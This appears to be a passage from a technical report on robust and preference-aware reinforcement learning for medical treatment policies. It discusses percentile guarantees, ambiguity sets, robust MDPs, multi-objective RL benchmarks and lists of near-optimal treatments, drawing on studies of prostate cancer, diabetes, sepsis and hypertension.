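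A designer can rule out mixed policies, but this makes the program harder to solve. The frequencies alone can't express this restriction, so the program needs a 0-or-1 variable for each treatment in each state. Ruan and colleagues obtain a mixed-integer program when they allow only policies without randomness. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, use similar variables for MDPs with several candidate models. They note that these problems are NP-hard and that exact solutions of this kind had been limited to small MDPs.

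A quicker option is to give each patient the most probable treatment for their state, but the guarantee then no longer applies, and the designer has to recalculate it for the new policy. In the example, everyone would get the moderate regimen, and the largest regret would be 1.6. A hospital that kept the lottery could draw once for each patient and stay with the result. As the example of the ill patient showed, this gives the same expected return as a new draw at every visit, and it avoids switching patients back and forth between treatments.

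A clinician can also use the probabilities to decide which question to ask. A mix of the aggressive and moderate regimens is a compromise between patients who want different things, so a patient who can say roughly what she wants doesn't need it. If patients state their preferences, one with w = 0.8 can have the aggressive regimen and one with w = 0.3 can have the gentle one, with no regret for either.

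## What the guarantee covers and when it fails

For the specialist's curve over w, the gentle regimen has a 90% guarantee of 0.43. If the curve describes variation between patients, a clinician could state the guarantee like this:

*At least nine in ten patients on the gentle regimen can expect a return of 0.43 or more, scored by their own trade-off between benefit and harm.*

She can check part of this claim by surveying a sample of her patients about their trade-offs, calculating each patient's return from the regimen's predicted totals for benefit and harm, and counting how many reach 0.43. The totals themselves are harder to check because they are averages over all the courses an illness might take, and each patient lives through only one, so she has to compare them with average outcomes in groups of patients.

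The guarantee may be false if the curve doesn't match the hospital's patients, if the reward leaves out something those patients care about, or if the transition model predicts the wrong outcomes. The threshold of 0.43 also means little unless returns are comparable across patients.

### The patients below the threshold

A 90% guarantee limits how many patients fall below the threshold but not which ones. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, 150 of them over 80. If 90 of the older patients and ten of the others fall below the threshold, the guarantee still holds, even though 60% of the over-80s are below it. The badly served patients may also be hard to identify from the records, since they might have nothing in common except their values, as the myeloma survey suggests.

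A prostate cancer study from October 2026, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, shows how harm can concentrate in a group that seems to be doing well. It simulates a rule called AT50, which pauses the drug abiraterone when PSA falls below half its starting value and resumes it when PSA returns to the starting value. The pauses keep some drug-sensitive cells alive to compete with the resistant ones. Among 1,000 virtual patients, the cancer took an average of 29.6 months to progress under AT50 and 15.8 months under continuous treatment. Yet 28% of patients progressed more than three months sooner under AT50 than they would have under continuous treatment.

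This harm affected 40% of patients in the third with the smallest share of resistant cells, but only 11% in the third with the largest share. The first group also averaged 37 months without progression under AT50, compared with 20 months for the second, so its average would have looked reassuring even if reported separately. These patients differ in how their tumours respond rather than in what they want, but a guarantee over rewards can hide harm to a group in the same way.

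A designer can ask for a separate guarantee for each group she is worried about, if she names the groups in advance and has enough data on each.

If the curve instead describes uncertainty about one correct reward, the 90% is not a share of patients, so counting patients cannot confirm the guarantee.

### A wrong reward distribution

A designer who doubts the specialist's curve can plan against an ambiguity set, a set of distributions any of which might be the true one. Ruan and colleagues include every distribution within a chosen radius θ of the designer's own, measured by Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest change in w, averaged over all patients, that turns one distribution into the other. Lowering every patient's w by 0.05 gives a distance of 0.05, and so does lowering one patient in ten by 0.5.

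The worst distribution in the set lowers a policy's average return by θ times the size of its treatment frequencies, for a suitable measure of size. In the example with a single w, the penalty is θ times the change in return as w goes from 0 to 1. That change is 18 for the aggressive regimen, 11 for the moderate one and 4 for the gentle one. With θ = 0.05, their average returns fall from 1.90, 2.05 and 1.20 to 1.00, 1.50 and 1.00. The gentle regimen becomes the best choice once θ exceeds about 0.12.

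The result for percentile guarantees is more surprising. Protecting a guarantee against the whole ambiguity set is equivalent to asking for a stricter guarantee under the original distribution. Ruan and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

- The designer's distribution is elliptical, a family that includes the normal distribution.
- The Wasserstein distance measures movement relative to the covariance of the rewards, so with a single weight the unit is one standard deviation.
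- The guarantee covers more than half of the distribution.

The true distribution need not be elliptical, as long as it lies within the radius.

The proof can be understood by thinking about how to break the guarantee most cheaply. Suppose the threshold lies z standard deviations below the mean return. To push more than a share ε of patients below it, the cheapest method is to move those who are only just above it. For a normal distribution, the guarantee survives if this costs at least θ:

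z(Φ(z) − (1 − ε)) − (φ(a) − φ(z)) ≥ θ

Here Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z, φ(z) is the height of the curve at z, and a is the value an ordinary guarantee would use, such as 1.28 for 90%. A computer finds the smallest z, no lower than a, that satisfies the condition. The table gives the results for the specialist's curve, starting from a 90% guarantee.

| Radius θ, in standard deviations of w | Equivalent ordinary guarantee | Value guaranteed by the moderate regimen | Value guaranteed by the gentle regimen |
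|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 95% | −0.66 | 0.21 |
| 0.06 | 99% | −1.79 | −0.20 |
| 0.13 | 99.9% | −3.05 | −0.65 |

This is convenient because a designer can use the same program as before and require 95% instead of 90%. But only very small radii give useful guarantees. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a radius of 0.06 allows w to move by an average of only 0.009. If the specialist thinks her median might be wrong by 0.05, the radius has to be 0.33. A set that large also contains distributions in which w moves by more than three standard deviations for one patient in ten, and the gentle regimen's guaranteed value drops to about −1.9. That is lower than the −1 it would give a patient who puts no weight on benefit. This happens because the formula lets w fall below zero. Restricting w to its proper range would prevent it, but then the shortcut no longer applies.

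In their experiments, Ruan and colleagues tune the strictness of the guarantee directly instead of choosing a radius. A clinician would probably find strictness easier to set, too.

#### The return-risk model

To avoid giving up too much average return, Ruan and colleagues propose a return-risk model, which maximises

λ × (worst average in the ambiguity set) + (1 − λ) × (worst percentile in the ambiguity set)

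This is still a second-order cone program under the same conditions and with an ordinary Euclidean distance for the average. With 160 states and 160 treatments, a commercial solver took 444 seconds and Ruan and colleagues' algorithm took 168.

They compared the return-risk model with four alternatives on randomly generated MDPs and on the factory machine problem. Each method learned from 100 to 500 sampled rewards, with 100 repetitions at each sample size. On the random MDPs, planning for the worst average gave a much higher average return but lower percentiles than planning for the percentile alone. The return-risk model matched or beat both methods on both measures, so its risk aversion did not visibly lower its average return. Planning for the worst case gave poor results on most measures, including the percentiles it might have been expected to protect.

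None of these tests was medical. The return-risk model had an advantage in them because both single-goal methods are special cases of it, and because Ruan and colleagues chose its settings by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-back data. It also reached higher percentiles than BROIL, but BROIL optimizes CVaR instead.

#### Planning without a full curve

A specialist may be willing to give ranges for w but not a full probability distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) describe uncertain parameters by nested sets, each with a stated level of confidence, and plan for the worst distribution consistent with them. Suppose the specialist says only that w is at least 0.45 with probability 50%, at least 0.3 with probability 90%, and never below 0. Every regimen's return rises with w, so the worst distribution puts 50% of the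 probability at 0.45, 40% at 0.3 and 10% at 0. The mean of w is then 0.345, and the average return is −1.79 for the aggressive regimen, −0.21 for the moderate one and 0.38 for the gentle one.

This approach needs no assumption about the shape of the curve, and Xu and Mannor show that it reduces to an ordinary robust MDP, which plans for the worst case within a single set. But it still relies on the stated probabilities. If the stated share of patients with a w below 0.3 is 10% and the true share is 30%, the plan does not protect against that error.

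### How many patients a test needs

Suppose a hospital has fixed a policy and a threshold and wants to check the guarantee with new patients. If more than 5% of all its patients would fall below the threshold, each randomly chosen patient has less than a 95% chance of reaching it, so the chance that n independent patients all reach it is less than 0.95ⁿ. This bound first drops below 5% at n = 59, where it equals 0.0485. If 59 randomly chosen new patients all reach the threshold, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of its patients would fall below it.

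| Largest share allowed below the threshold | Patients needed if none falls below | Patients needed if one falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |

These numbers are small enough for a single clinic, but they are valid only if the sample is random. Because of its low response rate, the myeloma survey could miss a group that 59 randomly chosen patients would include. Drawing 2,000 values of w from a fitted curve doesn't solve this, because it tests the policy against the curve rather than against patients.

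The calculation also fails if the designer uses the same patients both to choose the policy and to test it. With ten candidate policies, one may pass by luck. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among the ten corrects for this, but raises the number of patients needed from 59 to 104. By the same reasoning, separate guarantees for five patient groups, with 95% confidence in all five together, would take 90 patients per group, or 450 in total.

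### Learning from rewards that may be too high

A designer who doesn't know the true reward may still know how far the recorded reward could overstate it. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (Ishikawa and Tamano, 2026) presents PROWL, a method that uses this limit to learn treatment rules. PROWL handles a single choice between two treatments rather than a long plan. If R is a patient's recorded reward, from 0 to 1, and U is the most by which it could be too high, PROWL learns from R − U, or from zero if that is negative.

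The method comes with a lower bound on the true average reward of the learned rule. With probability at least 1 − δ:

true value ≥ estimated value − K × [ (KL + log(1/δ))/(ηn) + η/8 ]

The estimated value uses the lowered rewards from n patients. KL measures how far the learned rule is from a starting point the designer fixed before seeing the data, so the bound is weaker for a rule fitted closely to the sample. K is 2/p − 1, where p is the smallest chance any patient had of getting either treatment. K is 3 in a trial that splits patients equally. The learning rate η controls how strongly the data influence the rule.

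In such a trial with 4,000 patients and 95% confidence, the deduction is at least 0.058 even if KL is zero and η has its best value. The bound covers the average, so it doesn't limit how many patients do badly. It also applies to a randomised mixture of rules, but a clinic would normally want one fixed rule. Ishikawa and Tamano describe extending the bound to fixed rules as an open problem.

The first tests of PROWL used simulated patients. When the best treatment rule was simple and reward errors did not favour either treatment, PROWL did about as well as the best standard methods. When the recorded reward was too optimistic about one treatment for vulnerable patients, PROWL had lower regret than the alternatives, especially with large errors. PROWL was given the correct value of U in these tests, but a hospital would have to estimate it.

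Ishikawa and Tamano also used data from a randomised trial of electronic alerts that warn doctors about acute kidney injury. Their reward gives 0.60 for surviving 14 days, 0.25 for avoiding dialysis and 0.15 for avoiding worse kidney injury. To reflect disagreement over these weights, they let the first vary by up to 0.10 either way and the other two by up to 0.05, while keeping the total at 1. For each patient, PROWL uses the least favourable weights. A patient who survives without dialysis but whose kidney injury gets worse scores 0.80 instead of 0.85, and one who dies but avoids both dialysis and worse kidney injury scores 0.30 instead of 0.40.

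| Rule | Patients with an alert | Average lowered reward | Share free of death, dialysis and worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0% | 0.905 | 0.797 |
| PROWL | 50% | 0.904 | 0.795 |
| PROWL with U set to zero | 51% | 0.904 | 0.794 |
| Always alert | 100% | 0.900 | 0.783 |

PROWL had the best average among the learned rules, but never sending an alert did slightly better. The standard errors are 0.001 to 0.002, so we can't distinguish the top three rows from these data. The results therefore don't support using an alert rule that accounts for uncertain weights over sending no alerts.

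PROWL can also be too cautious. The example scores of 0.30 and 0.80 assume weights of 0.70 on survival and 0.20 on avoiding worse kidney injury, respectively. No permitted set of weights contains both, because that would leave only 0.10 for dialysis. Using different weights for the two scores makes sense if each patient has their own weights, but it is too pessimistic if one unknown set applies to everyone.

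### Returns on different scales

A guarantee across patients, like an average, depends on how the designer scales each patient's reward. The table shows the returns for the three patient groups from the earlier example, rescaled so that each group's worst regimen scores 0 and its best scores 1.

| Patient's w | Aggressive | Moderate | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
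| 0.8 | 1 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Return of the worst-off group | 0 | **0.62** | 0 |

On the original scale, the gentle regimen was best for the worst-off group. After rescaling, the moderate regimen is best.

This rescaling assumes that the gap between the worst and best regimens matters equally to everyone. The gap is only half a point for patients with w = 0.5, but it counts as much as the 4.2-point gap for patients with w = 0.8. The result also depends on which regimens are on the list. Adding a regimen with no benefit and a harm of 10 raises the aggressive regimen's worst-group score from 0 to 0.61 and the gentle regimen's from 0 to 0.50.

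A fixed scale does not depend on the list. Zhang, Steimle and Denton, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes for Medical Treatment Decisions*, measure rewards in QALYs, which assumes that a year of perfect health is worth the same to every patient. Many health economists accept this assumption as a principle of fairness, but a preference survey cannot confirm it.

Adding a constant to all of a patient's returns doesn't change regret, because regret compares two returns for the same patient. But multiplying the returns by ten multiplies the regret by ten, so the scale of each patient's returns can affect which regimen has the smallest maximum regret. On the original scale, the moderate regimen had the smallest, 1.6. If the designer sets every patient's harm coefficient to 1, the maximum regrets become 4 for the aggressive regimen, 8 for the moderate one and 21 for the gentle one, so the aggressive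 regimen has the smallest.

One kind of guarantee gives the share of patients who do better, by their own coefficients, than under a named alternative. This share doesn't depend on the scale, and a clinician can explain it to a patient more easily than a return of 0.43. In the example, all patients do better on the gentle regimen than with no treatment, and 70% do on either of the other two. But the measure counts a tiny improvement as much as a large one. It favours the moderate regimen over the gentle one because 70% of patients prefer it, however much the other 30% lose.

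### Outcomes the reward leaves out

If the designer leaves an outcome off the list of features, its coefficient is zero in every sample, so widening the distribution doesn't protect against it. Zhao notes that a policy can exploit such omissions and still be mathematically optimal.

In the prostate cancer study, for example, the main reward counts the months before the tumour grows 20% larger than at the start, whether or not the patient is taking the drug. An alternative definition counts growth only during treatment, so a tumour can grow during a break without lowering the score. Under that definition, withholding the drug whenever the rules allowed it scored 53.8 months, the same as the learned policies, and AT50 scored 52.6. Under the main definition, AT50 scored 29.6 and the learned policy 50.4, so the alternative hid nearly all of the difference between them.

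The main reward is incomplete too, because it counts only progression-free time and gives no weight to side effects or the burden of stopping and restarting treatment. The learned policy gave patients about 13 courses of treatment on average, compared with about six under AT50. Some patients may not mind this, but the reward contains no penalty for extra courses even if they do.

A designer can get limited protection against unlisted side effects by treating the reward for every combination of state and treatment as uncertain, as Ruan and colleagues do, instead of just the coefficients. An unlisted side effect then counts as an error in the rewards for the drug that causes it. But the designer doesn't know which drug that is, so the ambiguity set has to allow for errors in every reward. With an ordinary Euclidean distance, the penalty is smallest when a policy spreads its visits across many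 combinations of state and treatment. Asking patients which effects are missing would be much better than relying on this penalty.

### A wrong transition model

A wrong transition model makes the feature totals wrong for everyone. A robust MDP protects against this by planning for the least favourable transition probabilities in a set. Zhang and colleagues built one for type 2 diabetes. Every three months, a patient in the model can start metformin, a sulfonylurea or insulin. The probabilities of moving between ten blood sugar levels come from the records of 609 patients, and 99% confidence intervals show how far each probability might be wrong. An uncertainty budget limits how much the probabilities can deviate together.

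The table gives women's expected QALYs from birth to the first major complication or death. The policies differ only in how much deviation they protect against.

| Policy | QALYs if the estimates are correct | QALYs in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 65.74 | 64.47 |
| Moderate protection | 65.70 | 64.87 |

Moderate protection reduced QALYs by 0.04, about two weeks of healthy life, but improved the worst case by 0.40. Full protection reduced QALYs by 0.11 for women and 0.09 for men. When Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities at random, even the worst result was much better than the theoretical worst case, so full protection may be too cautious.

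The protected policy started insulin much sooner to avoid complications, whereas caution about rewards led to gentler treatment in the three-regimen example. Caution about the transition model and caution about the reward can therefore push treatment in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues' reward uses fixed numbers for the burden of each drug, so their plan accounts for uncertainty about blood sugar but not about how much a patient would mind injecting insulin.

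Much of the excess caution in robust MDPs comes from a simplification called rectangularity, which lets the probabilities in each state take their worst values independently. This makes the problem easy to solve, but Steimle et al. point out that the plan must then allow for everything going wrong at once. Modeling uncertainty about the distribution of the transition probabilities doesn't avoid this problem. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an introduction published in November 2026, proves that if the probabilities are drawn afresh at each step from an unknown distribution, the problem is equivalent to a robust MDP with fixed probabilities. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way to build the set of possible probabilities, which is to draw a Wasserstein ball around the estimates for each state and treatment.

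Steimle et al. instead use a list of complete models, each with its own rewards and transition probabilities. They look for one policy that does well across the list, judged by average performance, worst case, regret or a chosen percentile. A designer could pair each of three equations for heart risk with each of 20 surveyed reward vectors and plan for all 60 combinations. This handles uncertainty about rewards and transitions together and can include links between them, such as when frail patients both tolerate a drug badly and mind its side effects more. Computation is again difficult because these problems are NP-hard. In Steimle et al.'s tests on machine maintenance, using a list of models helped more when the models differed a lot. When they were similar, planning with average parameters was often nearly as good.

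#### Protection in the prostate cancer model

The prostate cancer study trained one policy on the standard model and another against an opponent that changes how the tumour behaves. In some months, the opponent chooses the most harmful of 32 settings for how fast the cells grow and how strongly sensitive cells hold back resistant ones. The table gives the average number of months before progression for the 1,000 virtual patients.

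| Condition | Standard policy | Protected policy | AT50 | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 50.4 | 48.8 | 29.6 | 15.8 |
| Opponent chooses in 25% of months | 39.1 | 46.6 | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| Opponent chooses every month | 17.5 | 23.3 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Random PSA errors of up to about 20% | 33.0 | 38.7 | 16.5 | 15.8 |

Compared with the standard policy, the protected policy lost 1.6 months when the model was correct and gained 7.4 months when the opponent chose in a quarter of the months. When the opponent chose every month, 29% of patients on the standard policy progressed more than three months sooner than under continuous treatment, compared with 0.6% on the protected policy.

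Protecting a policy against one fault only partly protects it against another. Under PSA errors, the protected policy averaged 38.7 months, while a policy trained with such errors averaged 44.5. Neither policy is designed to protect against a wrong reward. The opponent also varies only two parameters, although real tumours can develop new mechanisms of resistance. Zhao warns that a worst case that excludes the change that actually happens "provides false comfort".

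### Tests on real patients

No published trial appears to have treated patients using a policy with a percentile or CVaR guarantee over a reward distribution. Researchers have mostly tested the methods on random MDPs, machines, robots and simple insulin simulators. Ishikawa and Tamano's kidney study used real trial data, but that trial randomised patients to alerts or usual care, and no doctor followed PROWL's recommendations. The prostate cancer policies exist only in simulation. In a pilot trial of AT50, the median time to progression was more than twice that of a separate group on continuous treatment, but only 17 patients received AT50 and treatment was not assigned at random.

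Clinical evidence for learned treatment policies in general is scarce. Zhao finds that most studies in the field are retrospective, meaning they develop and score a policy on old records. The exceptions Zhao cites include a 2014 study of automated anaesthesia in human volunteers. Researchers who design health apps run randomised tests more often, because a badly timed message does little harm, but they usually measure short-term behaviour rather than health.

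Recent hospital studies follow the same retrospective pattern. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a steroid-dosing policy on one database and checked it on another. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports an insulin policy with an estimated reward of 0.0 on 920 test patients, compared with −1.29 for clinicians. On 649 patients from outside the original data, the policy scored −0.63 and clinicians scored −1.02, so the policy's lead fell from 1.29 to 0.39. "Distributional" here refers to random variation in results under one reward, not to uncertainty about the reward.

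Off-policy evaluation can give a useful average only if doctors sometimes made the same choices as the new policy and the records include the reasons for the doctors' choices. It can also rule out policies that the records can't support. Zhao recommends using at least two kinds of estimator and reporting how many decisions fall outside reliable data. Agreement between the estimators is useful but not conclusive, because they share assumptions about what the records contain.

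To test a guarantee over rewards, a hospital could use off-policy evaluation to estimate each feature total separately, then score the totals with the coefficients of surveyed patients. This would show what share of patients reach the threshold if the estimated totals are right. An error in one total would shift the scores of all the patients who value that feature, and surveying more people wouldn't reduce that error. The method also can't show how doctors would respond to the recommendations. Zhao's next steps are a silent trial, in which the software makes recommendations without affecting care, then limited use by clinicians, and then a controlled trial. A hospital that asked patients for their trade-offs before a controlled trial could compare outcomes between groups with different values. The same study could then test both the guarantee's medical predictions and its reward distribution.

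## Choosing the trade-off for each patient instead of in advance

The main alternative to one cautious policy for everyone is to choose a policy for each patient. The designer computes many policies in advance, and the doctor picks one after asking the patient which trade-offs they prefer. The hospital can also use patients' answers to test a guarantee.

### What it is worth to know a patient's weight

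In the example with three patient groups, giving everyone the moderate regimen yields an average return of 1.83, while giving each group its own best regimen yields 2.58. The difference, 0.75, is the value of learning the weight. It equals the average regret under the moderate regimen, because giving each group its best regimen removes that regret. The hospital should skip a long interview if the time and distress involved would reduce the average patient's return by more than 0.75.

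If the specialist's curve describes variation between patients, giving everyone the moderate regimen yields an average return of 2.05, while matching each patient perfectly to the regimen they prefer yields about 2.52. With a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.15, matching would add less than 0.001, because nearly every patient would prefer the moderate regimen. The spread of the curve determines how much the average return improves when doctors ask patients about their preferences, but it doesn't affect which fixed policy has the best average return.

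Asking one rough question can achieve most of the gain. Suppose the docter uses the ranges from the myeloma survey and asks whether the patient would accept 15 extra percentage points of severe side-effect risk for a 10-point higher chance of a year without progression. Patients with w above 0.5 say yes and get the aggressive regimen, while those with w below 0.5 say no and get the gentle one. The average return is about 2.43, or 81% of the gain from knowing w exactly.

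Wrong answers reduce this benefit. In the three-group example, suppose a questionnaire puts some patients in the wrong group, with either wrong group equally likely. With 20% of patients misplaced, the average return is 2.26, still well above 1.83. Once about 46% are misplaced, the hospital would do better to give everyone the moderate regimen. Some errors are also systematic. A few of the myeloma patients who always chose the lower risk of death may have done so to save effort, and software that treated those answers as their true preferences would keep them on weak treatments.

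### Policies that take the weights as an input

A designer who trusts the transition model can solve the MDP for a range of weights and store the resulting policies. In the three-regimen example, one of three policies is optimal for each value of w. These policies lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which improving one objective makes another worse.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains one neural network that takes the patient's state and the weight on each objective as inputs, so a doctor can change the weights without retraining the network. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) tested three such algorithms on intensive care records from MIMIC-IV, a large public database, with survival and a short hospital stay as the two objectives.

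Two of the algorithms are versions of Conservative Pareto Q-Learning (CPQL), which estimates the future return of each treatment. One version adds the weights to the network's input, and the other uses them to adjust how the network processes the patient's state. The third algorithm, PEDA DT, is a decision transformer, which treats a hospital stay as a sequence and predicts the next treatment. Bansal and Sharma compared the three algorithms with three fixed policies. One imitates clinicians, and they trained the other two, CQL and DDQN, with equal weights on both objectives.

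They scored every policy with weighted importance sampling, which reweights recorded cases as described earlier, and with fitted Q evaluation, which trains a second model to predict the policy's return. Higher scores are better, and the columns give the weight on survival.

| Policy | Importance sampling: 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Fitted Q: 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA DT | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.913 | 0.588 | 0.575 | 0.529 |
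| CPQL, weights added to input | 0.911 | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.259 | 0.323 | 0.352 |
| CPQL, adaptive | 0.912 | 0.874 | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.255 | 0.325 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 0.904 | 0.475 | 0.045 | 0.601 | 0.565 | 0.529 |
| CQL | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.590 | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| DDQN | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that PEDA DT is more flexible than the fixed policies, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because the two evaluation methods rank the policies differently. When only survival counts, PEDA DT ranks first under importance sampling, but its confidence interval is 0.621 wide. Under fitted Q evaluation, DDQN ranks first, although it doesn't take the weights as input, and PEDA DT scores the same as imitating clinicians.

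The importance sampling scores for CQL and DDQN also look suspicious. A fixed policy's return changes linearly as the weight shifts from one objective to the other, as it does for imitation. A flat line, like those for CQL and DDQN, means that the policy's estimated totals for survival and length of stay are equal, which would be a strange coincidence for two algorithms. The lines might be flat because a few stays dominate both estimates.

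PEDA DT's fitted Q score is 0.643 at a survival weight of 0.1, but only 0.588 at 0 and 0.612 at 0.2. A fixed policy's return changes linearly with the weight, so the policy used at 0.1 must score at least 0.643 at one of the two neighbouring weights, higher than PEDA DT scores there. To get that better result, a doctor would have to enter 0.1 instead of the weight they meant. The network therefore responds to the weights but doesn't reliably produce the best policy for them.

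In the benchmark, it is also unclear whose priorities the doctor's weights reflect. Bansal and Sharma treat length of stay as a burden on hospital resources, so a setting that favours short stays could benefit the hospital but harm the patient.

### Models trained for a range of weights

A doctor can re-plan for each patient only if the transition model works for different reward weights. Sharma and colleagues study simple models, which are easier to inspect but can't represent everything about a disease. Fitting such a model for predictive accuracy may waste its limited capacity on details that don't affect treatment. A decision-focused model instead uses the parameters that lead to the best treatment plans, even if its predictions are worse. But a model tuned for one reward can lead to poor plans under another.

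Their robust version chooses the model parameters θ that

maximise the average over w of J(w, θ), subject to J(w₀, θ) ≥ δ

J(w, θ) is the true return, under weight w, of the plan the software makes for w using the model. The constraint keeps performance acceptable at the original weight, w₀. Clinicians supply only the ends of the range for w, and the method treats every value in between as equally likely. Averaging over w differs from planning for the mean weight because the software makes a new plan for each w. The two would be equivalent if the same fixed policy were used for every w.

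Sharma and colleagues tested this on the glioma simulator that Yauney and Shah had used with fixed dose penalties. They set w₀, the weight on shrinking the tumour, to 0.75 and trained for weights from 0.5 to 1. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, plans from the robust model shrank the tumour by about 35%, compared with 20% for the ordinary decision-focused model. For patients who could tolerate more, plans from both models shrank it by about 50%. Re-planning took less than a second, so a doctor could do it during an appointment.

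The robust model produced better plans even though it described the drug less accurately. The model fitted for accuracy correctly learned that the drug concentration depends on the previous concentration and the latest dose. The robust model also made it depend on tumour size and time, and its typical error in predicting concentration was about twelve times as large. Because it overestimated the concentration late in treatment, the software held back doses when side effects mattered more. A clinician who inspected the robust model to learn about the drug would be misled. The method also needs an accurate simulator during training, and the one used here leaves out toxicity.

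### Treatment rules built on questionnaires

Patients rarely know their weights as numbers, but a questionnaire can provide evidence about those weights. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) credits Butler and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2018, for a single treatment decision. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models used to infer a hidden trait from a person's answers, such as ability from exam answers. Here the trait is how the patient weighs one outcome against another.

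Latent Utility Q-Learning extends the idea to several outcomes and any finite number of decisions. It estimates each patient's weights from the questionnaire and uses them to combine the outcomes into one score. It then works backwards from the last decision, as with the Bellman equation, to find the treatment with the best expected score given the patient's history and preferences. Because it learns from trials that record both preferences and outcomes, it doesn't need patients to compare whole courses of treatment. Such comparisons are usually unavailable because each trial patient goes through only one course.

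A related method, Survival Augmented Patient Preference Q-Learning, trades quality of life against survival. Templin and colleagues write that it also handles censoring, which occurs when a study ends or loses contact with patients before they die. Leaving those patients out would bias the estimates, since people who live longer are more likely to still be alive when the study ends.

Questionnaire answers leave some uncertainty about the weights, and the 2023 paper criticises earlier methods for doing little to account for it. Templin and colleagues describe Latent Utility Q-Learning as sampling from a posterior distribution over the weights, which in effect gives each patient a separate reward distribution. A designer could apply a percentile guarantee or CVaR to that distribution instead of using only its average.

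### Offering several acceptable treatments

A system can list several good treatments and let the patient and doctor choose, instead of asking for weights. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2011) proposed policies that assign a set of treatments to each patient state. Even the worst sequence of choices from these sets must achieve at least (1 − ε) times the best possible return.

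The sets of treatments offered in different years have to be chosen together because their losses add up. Suppose a patient makes ten yearly choices, and each listed treatment loses at most 0.01 QALYs compared with the best one. A patient who always takes the worst option could lose nearly 0.1 QALYs in total. If the total loss is limited, adding an option in one year can therefore rule out options in another.

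Milani Fard and Pineau applied their method to data from a trial of more than 4,000 people with depression. The goal was remission within four treatment steps, and the state recorded the current step and the patient's severity on a four-level scale. At the second step, the policy gave one treatment for each severity level with ε at 0, and between two and four with ε at 0.02, including drugs and cognitive therapy. A doctor could use longer lists the more she trusts her own judgement over the model.

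They also tested whether such lists help people, using a game in which players clicked through Wikipedia to find pages containing a given word. For three of the four target words, players who saw the software's suggestions found significantly more pages than players who didn't, and more than the software found alone. For "marriage", players with suggestions averaged 2.63 pages, compared with 1.94 for players without them and 1.88 for the software. For the fourth word, where the software was clearly worse than people, its suggestions made no significant difference. These results support combining human and computer judgement, but they are not direct evidence about doctors.

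In *Data-Driven Ranges of Near-Optimal Actions for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Marrero, Lavieri and colleagues built lists of blood-pressure treatments for 16.72 million American adults. They simulated each treatment many times and listed those that were not statistically different from the best. Because statistical significance depends partly on the number of simulations, a much worse treatment could stay on the list if there were too few, and a trivially worse one would drop off if there were enough. The comparisons also assume that the best treatments are chosen in later years, so they don't limit the total loss from repeatedly choosing other treatments on the list.

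#### What the 2026 hypertension study certifies

Song and Marrero instead limit the total loss, to 0.03 QALYs in the hypertension study described earlier. The limit holds under every forecast considered, even if patients choose at random or change their minds from year to year. They prove that finding a violation of such a limit is NP-hard when rewards and transitions can vary independently, so their software calculates an upper bound on the loss and adds a treatment to the list only if that bound is within the limit.

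For the typical patient with a flexible plan, meaning one that offers a real choice within the limit, the plan listed an average of 3.45 treatments for each combination of year and health condition. Of these patients, 98.4% could avoid at least one class of drug throughout; 95% could avoid thiazides, but only 15% could avoid angiotensin receptor blockers. Patients who always chose the fewest drugs lost an average of 0.0030 QALYs, about one day of healthy life, compared with those who always chose the highest-scoring option.

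Flexible plans were less common among patients with systolic blood pressure of 140 to 159 mmHg and a yearly cardiovascular risk below 0.5%. Of these patients, 64% had one, compared with 93.6% overall. Treatment with few drugs did better for them under some forecasts, and much more intensive treatment under others. For 3.4% of the adults with more than one treatment available, no plan could meet the limit under every forecast.

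The guarantee uses the designer's reward to measure the loss. Templin and colleagues note that such methods offer only treatments with nearly equal scores. A patient whose values differ greatly from the designer's may want a treatment that isn't on the list. Suppose the designer sets w = 0.7 in the three-regimen example and allows a loss of 1. The aggressive regimen scores 4.6, the moderate one 3.7 and the gentle one 1.8, so the list leaves out the gentle regimen, which is best for patients with w = 0.3.

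Adding uncertainty about w would shorten the list, because every option would have to be nearly optimal under every possible weight. If w could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, even the moderate regimen could lose 1.6, and the other two could lose more. This protects patients who choose without knowing their own values, but it prevents those who do know them from getting what they want. According to Song and Marrero, Laber and colleagues proposed a more suitable list in 2014. It keeps the treatments whose results are not inferior when outcomes such as benefit and harm are kept separate, so all three regimens would qualify.

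### Setting limits instead of weights

Clinicians may find it easier to name the highest acceptable rate of a side effect than to assign it a numerical weight relative to survival. A constrained MDP maximises one objective while keeping the expected totals of others within limits. In the three-regimen example, the moderate regimen is the best choice with a limit of 4 on harm. With a limit of 5, the best plan gives the aggressive regimen with probability 25% and the moderate one with probability 75%, for an average benefit of 7.75.

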